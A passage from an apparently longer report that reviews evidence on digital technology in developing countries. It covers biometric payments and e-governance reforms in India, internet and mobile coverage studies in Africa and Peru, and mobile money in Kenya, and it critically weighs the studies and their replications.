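In the trial districts, the new system cost the work scheme about $4 million a year, which went to the banks as a 2 per cent commission. At a wage of 130 rupees for a day of six and a half hours, the 22 minutes saved on each payment were worth about 7 rupees to a worker. Over all payments this comes to $4.5 million a year, more than the system cost. The estimated cut in leakage was 12.7 per cent of a $303.5 million wage bill, or $38.5 million a year. This was a transfer from officials to workers, not new wealth, but the purpose of the scheme was to get money to workers.

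Among people who had used or enrolled for the cards, 90 per cent of workers and 93 per cent of pensioners preferred the new system. But about 60 per cent of workers worried that the card reader would not work when they went for their money, and only 29 per cent would have left savings in the account.

The trial took place in eight of the state's districts, where the original banks had made very little progress by late 2009. The government had given their contracts to banks that had already made the system work elsewhere, and the state had solved the main problems before the trial. Senior officials also gave the project a good deal of attention. In VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* (2017), the same three economists warned that Andhra Pradesh was better administered than many Indian states, and that others might struggle to copy it.

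### Faster delivery and less fraud

The lottery tested the payment agents and the fingerprint checks together. To separate their effects, Muralidharan and colleagues compared villages and households inside the smartcard areas. About a third of the villages had not yet switched to the new agents. In the villages that had switched, the agents also paid people without cards, using a paper list.

Workers in the villages that had switched collected their pay 33 minutes faster than workers in the comparison areas, whether or not they had a card. Collection was no faster in the villages that had not switched. Leakage fell only among households with cards, by about 71 rupees a week. The researchers concluded that the reorganised delivery had made payment quicker and that fingerprints had reduced fraud.

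This is weaker evidence than the main results, because no lottery decided which villages switched first or who got a card. Households with cards probably included the more active workers. The researchers also counted ghosts as households without cards, which would make leakage look lower among cardholders even if the cards did nothing. The wait between work and pay fell by an estimated 7 days in villages that had not switched and 5 days in those that had, although both figures are imprecise. The conclusion about fraud is still plausible, because before the reform officials operated workers' post office accounts for them, which is hard to do when the bank requires the owner's fingerprint.

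Atanda (2019), in *Biometric Smartcards and payment disbursement*, reran the trial's original calculations on the same data and got identical results, most of which held up under other statistical methods. In one check, unlike in the original, people with cards collected their money significantly faster than people without them in the villages that had switched, so fingerprints may also have contributed to speed. This kind of replication can catch errors in the calculations but not in the survey, and it cannot show whether another state would get the same results.

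### A new flow of funds in Bihar

Bihar, one of India's poorest states, changed an earlier stage of the same work scheme. The reform altered how village councils got the money for wages, but not the last step, in which the money reached workers.

| Step | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | The council receives an advance | The council receives no advance for wages |
| Request for funds | The council certifies that it has spent the last advance, without naming any workers | A council official enters each worker's details and wages in an online database |
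| Approval | Subdistrict officials check the request and district officials authorise the transfer | The database triggers the transfer automatically |
| Record of who worked | The council enters the names later, often after several months | The names are already in the database |
| Payment to workers | The council sends a cheque and a list of names to the bank or post office | Unchanged |

The change could have either reduced or increased theft. Auditors could now check the names while villagers still remembered whether they had worked, which made fraud riskier. But under the old system only the village official could steal directly, and higher officials took a share in return for their approval. Village council heads surveyed put this share at 21 to 30 per cent of spending on average. Removing the higher officials let the village official keep more of any stolen money, which could have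 encouraged theft.

A lottery assigned the new system to 69 of 195 subdistricts, which together had 33 million people. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, describes the trial. Their co-author Santhosh Mathew had helped design the reform as head of Bihar's rural development department.

The system ran from September 2012 to March 2013, and spending was 24 per cent lower in the subdistricts that had it. The gap was widest, at 31 per cent, from January to March, after a freeze on central government funds and a two-week strike by officials had ended. Official records also showed 13 per cent fewer days of work, but the researchers' survey of 9,670 households found no such fall. Only about 3 per cent of households had worked on the scheme in those months, so the survey is imprecise, but it rules out a fall of more than about 1 per cent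 in days worked. The number of village projects did not change either.

If people did as much work for less public money, officials must have been stealing less. To look for direct signs of this, the researchers compared the names of six million registered workers with a census listing 34 million people, and found about 5 per cent fewer workers with no match under the new system. Officials also had to declare their personal wealth, and the typical official in the new system's subdistricts declared about 10 per cent less in cash, jewellery and other movable assets than officials elsewhere. Self-declared wealth is poor evidence by itself, since corrupt officials can lie, but it agrees with the spending figures.

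Workers gained almost nothing, and their pay came later. In the first four months, workers in the comparison subdistricts waited about 70 days for their wages, and the new system added another 46 days. Most village offices could not upload the data themselves, so officials saved up their entries for a trip to the subdistrict office. The bank now received many small requests instead of a few large ones, and it also waited until it had a big batch. The reform was aimed at corruption, but poor connectivity and equipment account for part of the delay.

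Officials lobbied hard against the system, and the state withdrew it in April 2013. At the time, the state government had only the official figures, which showed lower spending and later payments, so officials could argue that the reform was destroying the scheme. The household survey, which suggested that spending had fallen because less money was being stolen, took place between May and July.

The central government, which paid for the scheme and so kept the savings, had already begun to encourage a similar system in other states. The national version sent wages straight to workers' bank accounts and required officials to enter the data only once. Districts adopted it at different times between 2012 and 2015, which gave Banerjee and colleagues a natural experiment. Wage spending fell by 19 per cent in the year a district adopted the system, or by 14 per cent after allowing for each district's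 own trend. It stayed lower in later years, so officials apparently did not find a way round the system. The researchers had no household survey for the national version, so they could not confirm that the amount of work stayed the same, as it had in Bihar.

### Monitoring attendance in clinics

In Udaipur district, Rajasthan, a charity recorded whether government nurses came to work at village health centres, and the health administration was supposed to punish the worst absentees. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2016) report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* that nurses came to work far more reliably at first. After a few months, the administration began to let them claim more and more "exempt days", when they did not have to be at the centre. Eighteen months after the start, the scheme had no effect.

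The monitoring technology worked throughout, and the nurses evidently responded to penalties when supervisors applied them. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* attributes the programme's failure to supervisors' discretion over when to impose penalties. By contrast, in schools run by a charity that wanted its teachers to attend, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan found that time-stamped photographs of teachers, combined with attendance-based pay, raised both attendance and test scores.

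Better attendance also did little for patients in Udaipur. Even while nurses were coming to work, centres averaged less than one patient at any given time, down from two years earlier, so nurses' absence was not the only thing keeping patients away. Villagers may have given up on the centres after years of finding them closed, or they may have preferred private healers for other reasons.

Karnataka's government started a similar reform itself, using fingerprint readers to record attendance at rural health centres. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna evaluated it in a randomised trial and found that attendance among medical staff rose by 15 per cent. Babies in the areas with readers were 26 per cent less likely to have a low birth weight. But more women gave birth in larger hospitals instead of the monitored centres, and some staff may have profited by sending them to private practices. State and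 local officials were reluctant to use the records to punish anyone because they feared trouble with the staff. Staff at the monitored centres were in fact less satisfied, and the centres found it harder to recruit and keep nurses.

Karnataka's results are better than Udaipur's, and they show that a record can change behaviour even when managers rarely act on it. They also show that managers might not act because a rural clinic that loses its only nurse is worse off than one whose nurse is sometimes absent.

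### Stricter identity checks in Jharkhand

Andhra Pradesh never made fingerprints compulsory. Muralidharan and colleagues at first saw this as a loophole, because it let ghost workers stay on the rolls, but later concluded that it had protected real workers whose cards had not arrived or whose fingerprints would not scan. Stricter checks reduce payments to people who are not entitled to them, but tend to increase wrongful refusals.

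Jharkhand, a poorer state, took a stricter approach and required families to prove their identity by fingerprint when they collected their monthly subsidised grain from a ration shop. The same three economists studied the reform in a trial that assigned areas by lottery. The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage, and families who had not linked a biometric identity number to their ration card lost about 10 per cent of their benefits.

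The state then began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, and sent less if the records showed that a shop should have grain left over. Many shopkeepers had already sold the leftover grain illegally, so they passed part of the cut on to their customers. Leakage and the amount of grain that families received both dropped sharply. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the published version of the study, estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

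Jharkhand used broadly the same technology as Andhra Pradesh, but the money went to different people. In Andhra Pradesh, a worker with a card could claim wages that an official had been taking. A family in Jharkhand gained nothing from the fingerprint check and could lose its grain if the check failed. The harm came at least partly from how the state managed the change, since it could have phased the reform in more slowly or let families without a linked number collect grain as before.

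### Phone calls and tax collection

A monitoring system does not need much equipment. In 2018 the state of Telangana, once part of Andhra Pradesh, gave farmers nearly $1 billion in grants through local officials. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, working with Jeffrey Weaver, had a call centre phone farmers to ask whether they had received the money. In randomly chosen areas, officials learned in advance that the state would judge their work by these calls. The number of farmers who did not receive their grant fell by 7.8 per cent. The overall gain was small because most farmers were getting paid anyway, but the calls cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered.

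The farmers needed only a basic phone and could report by speaking, and the officials needed no training. The information also went to people who could act on it, without passing through the officials being monitored. In Udaipur, the supervisors who received the attendance records could also excuse the nurses.

Tax officials can take bribes to let a firm pay too little, or demand more than it owes. Oyebola Okunogbe and Victor Pouliquen studied electronic tax filing in Tajikistan, where firms had previously filed in person. They encouraged some firms, chosen by lottery, to file online. Filing online saved firms time and left average tax payments unchanged, but the effect on payments differed between firms. Those that had probably been evading tax paid about twice as much as before, most likely because they no longer met an official they could make a deal with. Those that had probably been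 honest paid less tax and fewer bribes.

James Dzansi and co-authors gave tablets to some of the property tax collectors in one Ghanaian municipality. The tablets helped them find properties in an area with few usable addresses. Collectors with tablets delivered 27 per cent more bills and collected 103 per cent more revenue than those without. Revenue rose more than bills did because the collectors learned which households were able and willing to pay, and spent more time on them. This is one of the largest effects of any device in the research on poor countries, and the device went to staff who already had a clear task and whose results were easy to count. The trial covered only one municipality, so it cannot show whether other local governments would do as well.

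### Who loses, and who enforces

In most of these systems, officials lost money or free time if the technology worked as intended. The table shows who lost and how senior officials responded.

| System | Who stood to lose | What senior officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcards, Andhra Pradesh | Worksite officials | Backed it strongly | Higher and faster payments |
| New flow of funds, Bihar | Village, subdistrict and district officials | Withdrew it after seven months | Less spending and the same work, but later pay |
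| National version of Bihar's reform | The same groups | Extended it to nearly all of India | Lower spending that lasted |
| Attendance records, Udaipur | Nurses | Allowed more exemptions | No effect after 18 months |
| Attendance records, Karnataka | Clinic staff | Rarely punished absence | 15 per cent higher attendance |
| Fingerprint checks, Jharkhand | Ration shopkeepers and families without linked numbers | Applied them strictly | Less leakage, but many families lost food |

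The gains lasted longest where someone senior kept the system going. But the trials did not randomise which governments enforced their systems, and those that did may have been better run in other ways. Jharkhand also shows that the value of enforcement depends on the rule officials are enforcing.

Some people who lose from e-government reforms have more power to object than others. Officials in Bihar could lobby the state government directly, while workers there had little reason to defend a system that paid them later. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials passed on many more bad stories than good ones about the smartcards, and the state nearly scrapped them in 2013. It kept them partly because trial results by then showed that most workers preferred the cards. Poor families in Jharkhand also lost out, but they had less influence than officials and shopkeepers.

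These trials support the institutions explanation more clearly than the school trials do. Changing who controlled the money had large effects in Andhra Pradesh, although few workers had much schooling and the state had connected only half of the payments. Taking control away from officials did not always help the people the programme was for. In Bihar, the money saved went back to the central government because nobody had planned to spend it on more work for villagers.

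### How often e-government fails

Officials and consultants often quote a 2003 figure from Heeks that is much gloomier than anything in the trials. He estimated that 35 per cent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) defines a total failure as a system that the government never used or abandoned immediately, a partial failure as a project that missed major goals or had significant undesirable results, and a success as one in which most of the groups involved reached their major goals without such results.

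These percentages are one researcher's rough estimate from the early years of e-government, not a count from a representative sample of projects. No full list of projects in developing countries exists from which to draw such a sample. The figures have also gained authority through repetition. Governance Now, an Indian magazine, attributes the same three percentages to "a World Bank study", so a reader who sees both versions might think two separate studies reached the same result.

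The category a project falls into depends on when somebody judges it. *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, a briefing from Heeks's own research group at the University of Manchester, classed the £12.4 billion computer programme of Britain's National Health Service as a partial failure, but added that people might judge it a success three, five or ten years later. Bihar's reform looked like a failure in April 2013, but two years later the central government cited the same trial as grounds for a national system.

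Under a strict reading of the definitions, the smartcards in Andhra Pradesh would also be a partial failure, because the state wanted to convert every payment and managed only half. Yet the time the programme saved workers was enough to cover its cost. The definition of success is also hard to meet for the projects that do the most to reduce corruption, because stopping theft has "undesirable" results for the thieves, who are one of the groups involved.

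A later review of why these projects fail, co-written by Kissaka, lists 18 causes, most commonly poor specification of what the system had to do. The list is useful to project managers, but it comes from studies of projects that failed. The Andhra Pradesh project worked even though it also had faulty card readers, missing cards and banks that did not deliver.

The trials cannot provide a better estimate of how often e-government projects fail. Governments and researchers rarely run randomised trials of systems that never worked, so the experimental evidence almost entirely excludes projects that collapsed at the start, which Heeks calls total failures.

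## Studies of internet access and phones on their own

Most of the programmes discussed so far came as packages, such as a laptop with a course for teachers or a card reader with a new way of paying wages. Phone companies and cable operators supply only a connection, so their networks offer a more direct test of the connectivity explanation. If poor connections are the constraint, incomes should rise where connections improve, even without training or changes to office rules. Companies rarely let researchers randomise where cables land or masts go up, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments.

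### Submarine cables and jobs in Africa

Older cables and satellite links limited Africa's internet capacity until ten new submarine cables landed on its coasts between 2009 and 2012. Each connected to a country's existing fibre-optic lines, so places near a line could get faster internet soon after the landing. The year a cable landed depended partly on how its construction went, which had little to do with local job markets.

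Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used these landings to estimate the effect of fast internet on jobs in 12 countries. They compared places close to a fibre line with places slightly farther away, before and after the cable arrived:

effect = change near the line − change farther away

Suppose the share of people in work rises from 60 to 67 per cent near the line and from 58 to 61 per cent a few kilometres away. The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, estimates the cable's effect as 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. It assumes that the share near the line would also have risen by 3 points without the cable.

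Hjort and Poulsen found that fast internet raised the share of people in work by 4.6 percentage points in household surveys from eight countries, 7.7 points in opinion surveys from nine, and 2.2 points in South Africa's labour force survey. Average incomes rose too. In the countries with data on firms, more businesses opened, and firms became more productive and exported more.

Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but workers with little schooling also gained. In the household surveys, the effect on employment was 6.1 points for people who had finished only primary school and 6.7 points for those with higher education. People who had not finished primary school had no measurable gain in those surveys but the largest gain in the opinion surveys, 11.3 points. These results do not fit the prediction that better internet mainly benefits the educated.

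Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reran the calculations and reproduced most of the results. Roodman (2024) tested the study harder in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, a comment with the same title as the original, and questioned its definition of "near". The original study counted places within about 560 metres of a fibre line as near and compared them with places from there to about 11 kilometres away.

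Most Africans with broadband get it from a mobile mast, which can serve people much farther than 560 metres from a line. The locations in the data are also too imprecise for such a narrow band, because the household surveys protect privacy by shifting each recorded location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually up to 5 in the countryside. In the opinion surveys, the people whom Hjort and Poulsen classed as near a line were supposed to have better internet, but they were less likely than the comparison group to have a strong 3G signal in 2014 (52 per cent against 69 per cent).

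Roodman first corrected some locations and restored interviews that the original code had dropped by mistake, then redrew the zones so that "near" meant within about 11 kilometres and the comparison area ran from there to 22 kilometres. One version measured the distance from fibre lines, and another from the junctions where local networks connect to them. Both matched actual broadband coverage much better than the original zones did.

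| Effect on the share of people in work, in percentage points | Original | Corrected data, same zones | Wider zones around lines | Wider zones around junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household surveys, eight countries | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Opinion surveys, nine countries | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour survey | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

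The averages in the last two columns have a standard error of 0.9, so they are compatible with both no effect and a gain of about 2 points. The gain for skilled work also disappeared. Most of what remained came from the household surveys, where the "before" and "after" rounds were almost nine years apart on average, long enough for many other things to change. Hjort and Poulsen had also found that areas near the lines became brighter at night, a common proxy for economic activity, but Roodman attributes most of the increase to a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010.

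Roodman's results leave open the possibility that fast internet creates jobs. With the wider zones, neither internet speeds nor internet use clearly rose more near the fibre than farther away after the cables landed. If both areas got better internet, comparing them would miss much of the benefit. The cables are therefore weak evidence either way, and the original figure of several points is probably too high.

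### Mobile broadband in Nigeria

*The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2020), a study of Nigeria, avoids the problem of rough locations. It uses a national survey that visited about 4,900 households in 2010–11 and returned to most of them in 2012–13 and 2015–16. The survey recorded where each household lived to within 45 metres. Three of the four largest phone companies supplied the position, height and power of each of their masts and the date it started working. The researchers used this information to calculate when each home first got a 3G or 4G signal.

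Between the first and last surveys, 3G coverage grew from 21 to 57 per cent of the population. Coverage by 2G, which allows calls and texts but very little internet use, grew only from 83 to 89 per cent. The study therefore mostly measures what happened when the internet reached places that already had phone coverage. It compares how each household's consumption changed after it gained coverage with how consumption changed in households without coverage.

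| Time since 3G or 4G arrived | Food consumption | Households in extreme poverty | Working-age people in the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one year | +6.2% | −4.3 points | No clear change |
| At least two years | +7.8% | −6.9 points | +2.6 points |
| At least three years | +8.9% | −6.8 points | +3.3 points |

Total consumption rose by 5.8 per cent after at least a year. The effect on poverty was smaller at a line of $3.20 a person a day than at the extreme poverty line of $1.90, and the effect at $3.20 could be due to chance.

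These are intention-to-treat effects because Bahia and colleagues counted everyone within range, online or not. If only a third of these households went online and the others gained nothing, each connected household's consumption would have had to rise by about 17 per cent. That would be a lot for a faster signal, so non-users probably benefited too, if the estimate is right. They could have asked a neighbour to look something up, or worked for a firm that uses the internet. Cheaper food is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found no effect on the prices of the five main foods that poor people bought. Mobile money is also unlikely, because only 2 per cent of Nigerian adults used it in 2014.

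More people entering the labour force could explain part of the gain, but not the gain in the first year, which came before any change in work. The published version, *The welfare effects of mobile broadband internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2024), still attributes much of the benefit to labour force participation. A blog post, *Mobile Broadband Internet Access is Proven to Reduce Poverty* (Vota, 2025), gives a larger rise in consumption for Nigeria, 10 per cent, and mentions evidence of lower poverty in rural Tanzania too.

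The gains went mainly to rural households, and food consumption rose about twice as much among households that started out poorer. Toyama's amplifier theory predicts the opposite, though some of the detailed results fit it better. Families whose head had finished primary school gained after one year, while the others may have gained only after three. Households headed by women had no significant gains, and Nigerian women were 32 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2017.

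Phone companies build first where they expect more customers, and those places might have been getting richer anyway. Bahia and colleagues checked whether households that got coverage late had already been doing better before it arrived, and found no significant difference. They also got similar results for homes that companies had not meant to cover but that received a signal because of the terrain.

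The 2020 version still has two weaknesses. Urban food consumption fell significantly after three years of coverage, which would be an unexpected effect of better internet. The researchers also calculated the margins of error as if each household were a separate test, although a mast usually reaches a whole neighbourhood at once. If something else improved life in a village that year, all of its households would gain together, so the true margins are probably wider.

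Four of the eight authors worked for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which has a stake in the result. The estimates may still be right, but an independent study would be useful.

First-time phone coverage seems to help more than a faster connection does. Bahia and colleagues cite research in rural Peru that found an 11 per cent rise in consumption when mobile coverage arrived. Blumenstock and co-authors randomly assigned new phone masts among 14 isolated areas of the Philippines and found that household income rose by 17 per cent and spending by 10 per cent. Fourteen areas are a small sample, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the phone company chose places that were already improving. One reason for the gains may be that nearly everybody can talk, which is how Toyama explained the success of phones.

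### Internet connections in Peruvian schools

*Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, 2023) used the gradual connection of Peru's state primary schools to the internet to study its effect on second-graders' test scores. The 2021 version (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone) covered 23,318 schools from 2007 to 2016. The researchers lined schools up by their year of connection, a method called an event study, to see how the effect changed over time.

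The gains were small at first but reached 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five years, close to the median for education trials. The growth probably came from schools getting better at using the connection. It did not come from the same children accumulating more time online, because a new class of second-graders takes the test each year. An earlier version of the study, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone's *Impact of Internet Access on Student Learning in Peruvian Schools*, covered only 5,903 schools and also found that gains in mathematics grew over time.

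These results are hard to reconcile with those for the XO laptops, which brought no gain and no upward trend in second-graders' exam scores over most of the same years. The laptop estimates were precise enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Schools' need for time to adapt isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the laptop schools had up to eight years.

However, the laptop trial took place in small, poor, rural schools, while the internet study covered state primary schools across the country, many of which probably had better-prepared teachers. A school connection, unlike a laptop given to a child, can also help a teacher find material for a lesson for the whole class. Pupils might therefore gain even if they rarely went online themselves, though none of the results above test this directly.

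The comparison groups also differed. By 2013, most comparison schools in the laptop trial had at least one XO laptop, while schools waiting for the internet had no connection from the programme.

The other possibility is that the internet study is biased. A lottery chose the laptop schools, but officials decided which schools to connect first, and an ambitious head teacher might both win a school a connection and improve its results. This bias could grow over the years, as the estimated benefit did. The internet study is still the best available evidence about school connections, but it is weaker than the laptop trial's evidence about laptops. The size of its estimated benefit depends on the assumption that the schools connected first would not have improved faster anyway, which a lottery would have made unnecessary.

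Where children get the connection may also matter, since Malamud and colleagues found no such gain from free internet at home in Lima.

### Within range but offline

The Nigerian results suggest that a new signal can raise average incomes even when most of the people it reaches stay offline. In 2024, 4.7 billion people used mobile internet on their own devices, according to ITWeb's report of GSMA figures. GSMA estimates that 38 per cent of the world's population live within mobile internet coverage but don't use it (the usage gap), and 4 per cent live outside coverage (the coverage gap). In sub-Saharan Africa, the usage gap was 65 per cent, or about 790 million people, according to Benamara (2025). GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026) gives figures for the whole continent.

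| 2024 | Use mobile internet | Have a signal but do not use it | Have no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25% | 65% | about 10% |
| Africa as a whole | 28% | 63% | 9% |

These are shares of the whole population, including babies, and about two in five people in sub-Saharan Africa are under 15, so the usage gap is unlikely to close completely. The count also leaves out people who go online only on somebody else's phone or in an internet café. Still, Africa's coverage gap fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2024, while its usage gap grew by nearly 20 points, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Of every 100 Africans, about 32 more had a signal in 2024 than in 2015, but only about 12 more were online.

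GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) notes that the people who still have no signal live mainly in poor, rural and thinly populated places. Masts there serve few customers each, so extending coverage to the last 4 per cent will cost more per person than it did elsewhere. Lack of signal is a connectivity problem in the narrow sense. For people in the usage gap, who have coverage but do not use mobile internet, "connectivity" has to mean something else, such as being able to afford a phone and data.

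Affordability is the largest barrier to mobile internet use, followed by a lack of digital skills, according to *Mobile tech added $240bn to Africa’s economy in 2025*, tech.africa's summary of GSMA's findings. Only 24 per cent of Africans owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56 per cent of people worldwide. About 28 per cent of Africans used mobile internet, so most smartphone owners were probably online. The main obstacle therefore seems to be getting a suitable phone.

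Price may not be the only reason. Some people whom surveys record as finding smartphones too expensive may be able to afford one but not buy it because they cannot read or are not interested in anything online. Operators also benefit if governments blame prices, because GSMA, which represents them, presents tax reform as a way to make mobile services more affordable.

Across low- and middle-income countries, adults in rural areas are 25 per cent less likely than those in cities to use mobile internet, and women 14 per cent less likely than men, according to Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?* Rural people have less money, less schooling and weaker signals, so these gaps do not show which shortage matters most. An experiment could separate their effects by giving some people phones, others data and others lessons.

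### Free data in Kenya

In 2017, Tavneet Suri of MIT and Kamal Bhattacharya began an experiment that isolates the obstacles remaining once people have a suitable phone. Working with a large Kenyan phone company, they picked 6,000 customers who had a data-capable phone but had not used data for six months. *The Impact of Internet Connectivity in Kenya*, by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, describes three groups. One received 15 gigabytes of free data every three months, 45 in all. Another received 5 gigabytes every three months, and the third received none.

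The researchers also sent text messages to the people with free data, explaining how to get online and how to search for information, training and jobs. They planned to measure the effects on work, skills, borrowing, internet use, and political and social attitudes. In March 2019 IPA still described the results as forthcoming.

The trial's customers had a signal and a suitable phone, so it tests whether the price of data was holding such people back. If free data brought them online and improved their incomes, that would suggest it was. If they left the data unused, they more likely lacked skill or interest. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the same people got both the data and the messages. The two amounts of data help a little, since a larger gain from 45 gigabytes than from 15 would suggest that the data itself contributed. For AI, the price of data may matter less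 than for web browsing, because a chatbot's text answer is usually much smaller than a web page.

The trial leaves the question open for most people in Africa's usage gap, because they do not own a phone that could use the data.

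## Mobile money where it spread and where it failed

Mobile money needs neither mobile data nor a smartphone, so it avoids the obstacles that keep most people in Africa's usage gap offline. Customers keep a balance in an account tied to their phone number and send money through a text menu that works on the cheapest phones. In 2025 people used 593 million of these accounts at least once a month and moved $2.1 trillion through them, according to *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), GSMA's yearly survey of providers.

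Mobile money is the usual example of leapfrogging, because many of its customers had never had a landline or a bank account. But it failed in several countries where phones were just as common, and those failures help show what a phone-based service needs besides phones.

### How a payment works

Suppose a woman who works in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a village.

1. She takes the cash to a cash agent, usually a shopkeeper, who exchanges cash for mobile money. The agent sends 1,000 shillings from the agent's own phone balance to hers.
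2. She opens the money menu on her phone and enters her mother's number, the amount and a secret code.
3. Her mother's balance rises almost at once, and both of them get a text message as a receipt.
4. Her mother can pay a shop directly from her phone. If she wants cash, she sends the balance to an agent in the village, who hands her the notes.

The phone company charges a fee for some of these steps and pays the agents a commission. *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (Batista and Vicente 2023) describes how staff of mKesh, a service in Mozambique, taught villagers to use it in 2012 with 76 meticais (about $3) of free trial money. Customers spent 20 meticais in the agent's shop, paid a fee of 1, and learned that a transfer would cost 5 more, which left 50 to withdraw. A fee of 5 on a transfer of 50 is high, at 10 per cent, but bus drivers who carried money to Mozambican villages typically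 charged 20 per cent and did not always deliver it.

The weak point is the agents' supply of cash. Suppose a village agent starts the day with 5,000 shillings in notes and 5,000 on the phone. If ten customers each withdraw 500 shillings, the agent has no notes left and 10,000 on the phone. The agent then has to turn away the next customer who wants cash and go to a bank to change the balance back into notes. City agents tend to run out of phone balance instead, because migrants deposit money in the city and their families withdraw it in the villages. The Mozambican project therefore recruited only shopkeepers who had a bank account and plenty of cash in the business, and only in districts with a bank branch.

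### A cheaper way to send money home

Kenya's service, M-PESA, began with a £1 million grant from the British government to the phone company Vodafone. Its designers expected it to specialise in small loans, but customers were more interested in sending money (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019, *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*). The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA as a transfer service in March 2007.

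Nobody had to give out phones, because most households already had them. By the time of Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), 96 per cent of Kenyan households had a mobile phone and the same share had at least one M-PESA user. Users could get cash from 110,000 agents, while the country had only 2,700 cash machines. In the Mozambican villages, 97 per cent of the households researchers approached had a phone number.

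The service also replaced ways of sending money that people were already paying for. *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age* (Lee, Morduch and colleagues, 2021) reports what focus groups in Bangladesh said in 2018 it cost to send 4,000 taka ($48) from the capital, Dhaka, to the rural north-west. The costs in the table include travel and lost working time for both sender and receiver.

| Method | Cost in taka | Time |
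|---|---|---|
| A relative travels to Dhaka to fetch it | 990 | 2 days |
| The migrant takes it home | 780 | 1 day |
| Post office | 340 | 3 to 7 days |
| Bank account | 233 | 1 day |
| Bus driver | 200 | 1 day |
| Mobile money | 79 | Instant |

### Coping with bad years in Kenya

Many poor families rely on relatives to send money when a crop fails or someone falls ill, and the money helps only if it arrives in time. In a 2014 study that Lee and colleagues summarise, Jack and Suri followed Kenyan households through such shocks. Households without M-PESA cut their consumption by an average of 7 per cent, while those with it kept theirs steady. Users were more likely to receive money after a shock, and it came from a wider range of people. The effects were strongest among the poorer three-fifths of households.

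This finding is about when people consume, not how much they consume on average. A family that borrows from relatives in a bad year and repays them in a good one is safer, but on average no richer. In a 2016 paper, Suri and Jack examined whether M-PESA also made people better off in the long run.

They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned several times up to 2014. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because better-off Kenyans signed up first. Suri and Jack instead counted the M-PESA agents within a kilometre of each home, and compared households that gained many agents between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same administrative area that gained few:

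consumption in 2014 = b × agents gained within 1 km, 2008–2010 + household characteristics + effect of the area

Here b is the effect of one extra agent. It covers everyone living nearby, whether or not they used the service.

| Effect of one extra agent | All households | Households headed by women |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
| Growth in consumption, 2008–2014 | −0.3% (could be chance) | +1.4% |
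| Share living on less than $1.25 a day | −0.7 points | −1.5 points |

A quarter of households gained at least six agents, while more than half gained none. Among households headed by women, six extra agents went with 18.5 per cent higher consumption and a rate of extreme poverty 9.2 percentage points lower. Suri and Jack multiplied the effect per agent by the average number of agents gained and by the number of households in Kenya. They concluded that mobile money had lifted at least 194,000 households, 2 per cent of the total, out of extreme poverty. (The percentage implies about 9.7 million households, although the same paper gives the total as 5 million.)

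The evidence is much stronger for households headed by women than for other households. When Suri and Jack measured growth in consumption, to account for differences that already existed in 2008, the average gain disappeared. That comparison may understate the gain, because M-PESA was more than a year old in 2008 and could already have raised some families' consumption.

Suri and Jack also estimated that M-PESA led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 times in 100. The evidence that women left farming is much stronger.

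By 2014 the researchers had also lost 35 per cent of the original households outside Nairobi, and they had dropped Nairobi from the survey. The results on consumption and poverty held in villages where they had lost only 17 per cent of households.

### The case against the Kenyan estimate

Bateman and colleagues criticised the 2016 paper on several grounds, some much stronger than others. They wrote that it had no control group and followed only people who took part. Both claims are mistaken, because households that gained few agents nearby served as the comparison group and the sample included non-users.

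A better version of the same objection is that agents open where customers have money, so prosperity could bring agents instead of the reverse. Suri and Jack had tested for this. Households' characteristics in 2008 did not predict where new agents would open over the next two years, and neither did food consumption in 2007, before many agents existed. They left out agents who opened after 2010, when companies were probably choosing places more carefully. These checks weaken the objection but cannot rule it out, because agents might have known that a market town was about to grow, and an earlier survey would not have shown it.

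Bateman and colleagues also pointed out that many small businesses fail. A government survey found that almost 46 per cent of Kenya's small firms closed within a year of opening. This barely weakens the estimate, because Suri and Jack measured what families consumed in 2014, after many of those firms had closed.

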